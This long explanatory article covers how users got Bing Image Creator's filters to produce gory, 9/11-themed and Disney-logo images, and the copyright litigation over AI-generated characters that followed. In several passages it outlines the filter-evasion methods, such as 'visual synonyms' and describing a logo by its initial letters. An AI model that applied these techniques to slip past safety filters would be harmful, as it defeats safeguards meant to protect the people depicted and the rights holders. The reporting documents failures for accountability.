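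Whether annoying 160 users is justified depends on the picture being blocked. Many people would say it isn't justified for Kirby in a cockpit, but fewer would say so for the antisemitic propaganda from 4chan. Unless the filter can distinguish between them, the same strictness setting applies to both.

Microsoft could also have reduced both errors at once with a better filter. The next reports about the tool suggest that the filter could have been improved.

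### The prompt that Microsoft wouldn't accept as a bug

In early October Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, found a prompt that made Bing Image Creator draw people with gruesome injuries. Much like the cartoon prompts, it relied on visual synonyms, which describe how something looks instead of naming it. Variations produced pictures of mutilated people, including women, members of ethnic minorities, and politicians such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

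Microsoft had just begun offering up to $15,000 for reports of flaws in Bing's AI. McDuffie submitted his prompt twice, and Microsoft rejected it both times because it didn't meet the company's requirements for a security vulnerability. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, submitted it too and got the same rejection by email. He then used Bing's form for reporting problematic pictures and heard nothing for a week. Fowler reported this in The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023).

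Microsoft responded once Fowler approached it as a journalist. Its spokesman, Donny Turnbaugh, first gave a familiar response about unintended uses. On 27 November he conceded that "there is more we could have done". On 5 December the company said that the prompt had used "very specific language" to get past its system, and that it had improved its safeguards against this and similar prompts.

In this case, unlike the "twin towers" one, Microsoft confirmed a change and an outsider tested it. The original prompt no longer worked. But after McDuffie changed a few words, the tool again drew injured faces and necks, though with less blood, and only sometimes withheld the picture. Microsoft was therefore right about the exact prompt but at best partly right about similar ones.

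Fowler also tried the prompt on half a dozen competitors, and all but one refused it. OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 also refused. This is good evidence that such pictures were avoidable, since the same model with different safeguards didn't produce them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had the better filter overall, because Fowler tested only one prompt and didn't count false refusals, which were common when Cheng and colleagues later tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT.

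Fowler interpreted Microsoft's references to unintended uses as blaming users. Microsoft accepted some blame in November, but only after a columnist had called its chief communications officer. McDuffie's reports through the official channels had achieved nothing.

### An engineer's warnings

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found ways around DALL-E 3's safeguards in early December 2023. Microsoft advised him to tell OpenAI, and he did. He then published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and by his account Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it.

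Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general about the matter in January 2024, after sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift had spread online. In the letter, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Engineer Says Company Thwarted Attempt To Expose DALL-E 3 Safety*, he called the Swift pictures an example of the abuse he had feared. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He asked the company to withdraw the image generator, by then called Copilot Designer, until it was safer.

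In Jones's main example, unlike the Kirby case, the request really was harmless. He typed only "car accident", and some of the pictures included a sexualized woman he hadn't asked for. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Jones said the core problem was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the issues. This agrees with Fowler's test. Microsoft thanked Jones and said it had recommended its internal reporting channels.

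The tool changed within days. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that it now refused the prompts "pro-choice", "pro life", "four twenty" (slang for marijuana) and the misspelling "pro choce". It also rejected requests for children with assault rifles, and warned that users could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft told the broadcaster CNBC that it was "putting additional controls in place", again without saying what they were.

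Blocking "pro-choice" prevents some ugly pictures, but it also prevents harmless posters for one side of the abortion debate. Microsoft had already briefly blocked the word "Disney" in 2023, 404 Media found. Complaints continued in December 2024, when Windows Latest (2024) reported trouble with the phrase "short black hair".

### The tool in 2026

Bing Image Creator no longer depends on OpenAI. In November 2025 Microsoft added its first in-house image model, MAI Image 1, as an option alongside OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena*. In July 2026 a successor, MAI Image 2.5, became the default, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. That announcement includes figures for cost and speed in other Microsoft products, but none for how often the model accepts prompts it should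 refuse or refuses prompts it should accept. In August Microsoft's product page still listed DALL-E 3 as an option, though the page may have been out of date.

Users can enter up to 200 prompts a day, which allows a lot of trial and error. Repeated violations can lead to an automatic suspension, and users can appeal permanent suspensions.

Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use*, in the version online in April 2026, allow the company to block prompts that are "likely to lead to" forbidden material, even if the wording breaks no rule. That would cover Cole's SpongeBob prompt. But Microsoft promised something very similar when it opened the tool in March 2023, and the prompt still worked that October.

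The terms also require users to cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees if their use of the tool leads to a claim. Organizations can use a form to ask Microsoft to limit pictures involving their names or brands. Fowler had used the same form to report pictures of severed heads.

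## What the legal record says about copyrighted characters

Reporters noticed that Bing Image Creator refused politicians' names but accepted SpongeBob, Kirby and Mickey Mouse, even though the characters' owners employ many lawyers. Microsoft never explained the difference. Copyright protects a character whether or not a picture deceives anyone, but the company may have worried more about deception, because fake pictures of politicians can mislead voters and a picture of SpongeBob in a cockpit is unlikely to.

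### Copying SpongeBob

American copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and make new works based on it. Courts also protect distinctive characters separately from the films or comics they appear in. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that a federal court in California recently found dozens of well-known film characters distinctive enough for this protection. SpongeBob would almost certainly qualify for it too.

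Direct infringement means copying or distributing a protected work oneself without permission. A picture of SpongeBob reproduces his face, body and clothes even if it puts him in the cockpit of an airliner. It is less clear who did the copying. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* says this depends on whose deliberate act produced the copy. Here, the user typed the character's name and the software drew the picture. A user who then posted the picture on X also distributed it, and can't easily blame Microsoft for that.

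Contributory infringement means legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. The copyright owner might argue that Microsoft helped a user infringe by making the SpongeBob picture, but this claim fails if the user did nothing unlawful. A related rule, vicarious liability, applies to a company that could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it. Microsoft could control what its tool drew, but the tool was free, so an owner would struggle to show that Microsoft profited directly.

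Fair use is the main exception. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The SpongeBob picture copies the whole appearance of a creative invention, which copyright protects more strongly than a factual work. In favor of fair use, the user made a joke and probably earned nothing from it, and the picture is unlikely to replace a licensed SpongeBob poster. Paramount, which owns SpongeBob, might find the picture embarrassing, but copyright law mainly protects against lost sales and license fees.

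In copyright law, a parody has to comment on the work it borrows from. Satire uses a borrowed work to comment on something else, so the satirist needs a separate reason for borrowing. The Bing pictures seem to be mostly about 9/11, or about how easily the filter failed. Users made much the same joke with Kirby, Mickey Mouse and Walter White, which suggests that SpongeBob was not the target. A defender could argue that the picture does mock SpongeBob's innocence, because the joke works only if a cheerful children's character is doing something monstrous. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

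Cole has a better defense than most of the people who made these pictures. Fair use traditionally covers news reporting, and she published her SpongeBob picture to show that Microsoft's filter didn't work.

### The user, the company or nobody

Midjourney, an image company that several film studios are suing, has argued for holding users responsible. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company argues that its service is a means of expression for users and makes pictures only at their direction. This argument fits the SpongeBob picture fairly well, because Cole's prompt named SpongeBob. It fits less well when a user only describes a famous character and the model draws that character, which a study by He and colleagues found happens often.

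Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) collected lawyers' arguments on the other side. Robert Rosenberg said YouTube hosts videos that other people made, whereas "Midjourney created the work". Kelsey Farish thought it was weak for a company to give consumers such a tool and leave them to comply with the law, since they may know nothing about copyright or how the company trained the model. Cole's 13-word prompt did not describe SpongeBob, so the model supplied everything about his appearance.

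The studios also argue that Midjourney could block their characters, since it already blocks adult content and gore. That argument would be awkward for Microsoft because its tool had refused to draw Julius Caesar petting a cat a week before it drew SpongeBob in a cockpit.

It is also possible that nobody infringed. Randall McCarthy told Bloomberg Law that a machine's output may be only a step toward a finished work, and that the law has never made people guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". This argument doesn't help much with the Bing pictures, which users apparently posted unedited. Fair use is a more promising defense. If it covers the user's joke, Microsoft isn't contributing to any infringement. A copyright owner could still accuse Microsoft of direct infringement, and a court might view a company supplying pictures to millions of people differently from one person making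 a joke.

No court is known to have applied these arguments to the 9/11 pictures. The press coverage mentions no lawsuit over them by the owners of SpongeBob, Kirby, Mickey Mouse or the Evangelion pilots, though an owner may have complained privately. Six weeks later Disney reportedly complained to Microsoft about other pictures.

### The week Bing refused "Disney"

404 Media reported that people had been using Bing Image Creator to make fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos since at least May 2023. In October, pictures styled as a Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust spread from 4chan. On 17 November, the Financial Times quoted a person "familiar with Disney's approach" as saying that Disney had reported concerns about infringement of its intellectual property. By then the tool was refusing prompts containing the word "Disney". Microsoft soon allowed the word again, but the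 Financial Times reported that the tool no longer drew the Disney logo accurately.

404 Media tested the tool the following Monday. At first it blocked the word "Disney". The reporter then asked for a mermaid film poster with the logo of a very popular children's studio whose name "starts with a D and ends with a Y", and got a slightly blurry Disney logo. The block on "Disney" was as easy to get around as the one on "twin towers". A few minutes later the tool accepted "Disney logo" and drew it perfectly every time. The word "Disney" alone now produced characters such as Donald Duck in front of the Disney theme park castle.

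The posters raised a question of trademark law as well as copyright, because a logo identifies who made something. A fake poster with a real Disney logo might lead people to think Disney made the film. That could explain why Disney reportedly complained about the logos but apparently not about Mickey Mouse in a cockpit. But the report of the complaint rests on one anonymous person, and nobody has published the complaint, so it may have covered the 9/11 pictures too.

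The OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* lists seven articles on the episode from 17 to 20 November. According to one headline, Microsoft changed the tool "to avoid Disney lawsuit", but the entry doesn't mention any lawsuit being filed. The entry's machine-written explanation presents the infringement as fact, although no court had ruled on it.

### Who Microsoft promised to protect

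In September 2023, shortly before the 9/11 pictures appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief legal officer, Hossein Nowbar, promised that the company would defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot products, and pay any judgment or settlement. The promise covered paid Copilot services and Bing Chat Enterprise. It applied only if the customer had used the "guardrails and content filters" built into the product.

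Microsoft's promise covered only commercial customers, so it did not protect people who made SpongeBob pictures at home with the free tool. The tool's 2026 terms instead make the user pay the cost of a claim. Even a business might not be protected, because the promise required customers to use the filters. A customer who rewords a prompt until it passes has left the filter on, but Microsoft could argue that getting around a filter isn't using it.

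Microsoft's promise affected who would pay for a lawsuit but not whether the pictures were lawful. The company may have expected to win such cases or to face few of them.

### The studios sue

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it on 4 September. The court in California combined the cases that November. Warner's complaint includes Midjourney pictures of Batman, Bugs Bunny, and Tom and Jerry, the pair in the earliest known 9/11 picture from Bing. Warner wants up to $150,000 for each work infringed and an order to stop Midjourney from using Warner's characters.

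The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement in both training its models and producing pictures. Midjourney may be easier to hold directly liable for training, as Brooklyn Law School points out, because users play no role in it. Midjourney replies that training is fair use, and cites two 2025 cases in which federal judges ruled for Meta and Anthropic over training on books. In those cases the authors had not shown that the models produced copies of their books, whereas the studios have pictures of Batman that Midjourney produced.

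The studios brought a similar case in September 2025 against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax had advertised the generator as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The company used the studios' characters in its promotional material and sponsored tutorials on making videos such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, according to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

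On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reported his finding that the studios "plausibly allege" widespread and intentional infringement. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the studios haven't proved anything yet. But Blumenfeld accepted that the characters were protectable and that sample pictures made by the studios' own lawyers were enough to support the claim about output. He also accepted that MiniMax's advertising could amount to encouraging users to infringe.

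A copyright owner suing Microsoft could use much of this reasoning, because Bing drew famous characters just as readily. The main difference is in the advertising. No reporter who covered the 9/11 pictures described Microsoft promoting the tool with SpongeBob or Mickey Mouse. A Supreme Court ruling two months before the MiniMax decision made this difference much more important.

### The Supreme Court's limit

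The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) concerned music piracy. Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices that subscribers' connections were being used to infringe copyright. Sony argued that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve those subscribers, and a jury awarded $1 billion. The Court rejected the contributory infringement claim on 25 March 2026.

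Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. An owner can show this intent in one of two ways:

- The provider encouraged infringement through specific acts, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by promoting its software as a way to get films and music without paying.
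- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984 because people could lawfully record programs to watch later.

A company is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. Before the Cox ruling, courts had often found companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seems to have rejected that test. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit, and would have left room for other claims, such as aiding and abetting.

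Under this rule, a contributory claim against Microsoft over the SpongeBob picture would probably fail. Bing Image Creator has many lawful uses, and an imperfect filter is a failure to prevent infringement, which the majority said can't create liability by itself. Disney's complaint of November 2023 probably wouldn't change this, because it would show only that Microsoft knew of possible infringement.

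In a copyright case about text, a New York judge refused in August to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

The Cox ruling doesn't apply to direct infringement, however. Bing's model generated the images of SpongeBob itself, while Cox provided an internet connection that carried files other people had copied. If courts decide that the company running a model makes the copy, a copyright owner doesn't need to show that the company encouraged anyone to infringe.

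### Midjourney's motion

One of the MiniMax defendants cited the Cox ruling in April 2026, but the contributory claim survived because of the advertising. Midjourney tried the same argument in July, when it asked the court for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argues that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service to infringe, and that the studios haven't described any real encouragement.

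The studios replied in August that their complaints are full of allegations about Midjourney's intent, and that the motion fails to address their claim of vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). One of their main examples is Midjourney's Explore page, which displays subscribers' pictures, allegedly including some of the studios' characters. Warner says the page encourages subscribers to make more of them. This is weaker evidence than MiniMax's sponsored tutorials, because a gallery can show Batman without inviting anyone to copy him. In a further brief on 25 August, Midjourney dismissed the studios' examples as unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties.

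The vicarious claim may be stronger. Midjourney charges subscribers between $10 and $120 a month, while Bing Image Creator was free. But Cox also charged its subscribers, and an appeals court found that it hadn't profited directly from their infringement. The studios would need to show that people pay for Midjourney partly because it draws characters like Batman.

The motion was still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), and there seem to be no reports of a ruling since. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct infringement claims will continue. On 29 September the court approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models.

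### Who typed the prompt

Midjourney also asked to see every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried while preparing the complaints, along with the resulting pictures. On 15 June 2026 the court ruled that the studios have to disclose only the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints and any other pictures those prompts produced at the time. It treated the other attempts as lawyers' preparatory work, which opponents can almost never obtain.

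Midjourney objected that the studios could present pictures they had engineered themselves as examples of infringement by users. The court thought this unlikely to distort the damages, because the lawyers' unused attempts were tiny in number compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' characters. The two sides were already working out how to take a statistical sample of those prompts.

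A picture that a studio's lawyer requested shows that Midjourney can draw Batman, but not that any customer asked for him, and a contributory claim needs customers who infringed. The unused attempts could show how often Midjourney refused or failed to draw the character. In *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues that the order makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture, which many people consider relevant. As a possible remedy, she suggests that if a company shows that it tried to prevent such pictures, the studios might then have to show that its safeguards didn't work.

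The evidence about Bing has the same weakness, because Cole made her SpongeBob picture to test the tool. Her picture shows what Bing could draw, but the Evangelion picture that @TolstoyBB posted is better evidence of what ordinary users did with it. A copyright owner suing Microsoft would want a sample of users' prompts, including the ones Bing refused, which only Microsoft could supply.

### Disney's license to OpenAI

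In December 2025, while it was suing Midjourney, Disney announced a three-year agreement to license its characters to OpenAI. The agreement would let people make videos with Sora and pictures with ChatGPT using characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney was also to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. It expected the first fan-made videos in early 2026.

On 24 March 2026, the day before the Cox ruling, OpenAI said that it was dropping Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). 404 Media's *Disney’s OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* reports that Disney withdrew before the public could make anything with its characters. The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) cites insiders who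 said that the companies had never finalized the deal and that no money had changed hands.

The agreement could still matter in the Midjourney case. If AI companies are willing to pay to use characters, unlicensed pictures may cost the studios license fees, which would count against fair use. The June order requires the studios to produce documents showing when they approved AI pictures or videos of their characters for consumers. The deal collapsed before anyone paid, so it is fairly weak evidence of a licensing market, but it shows that Disney was willing to license its characters.
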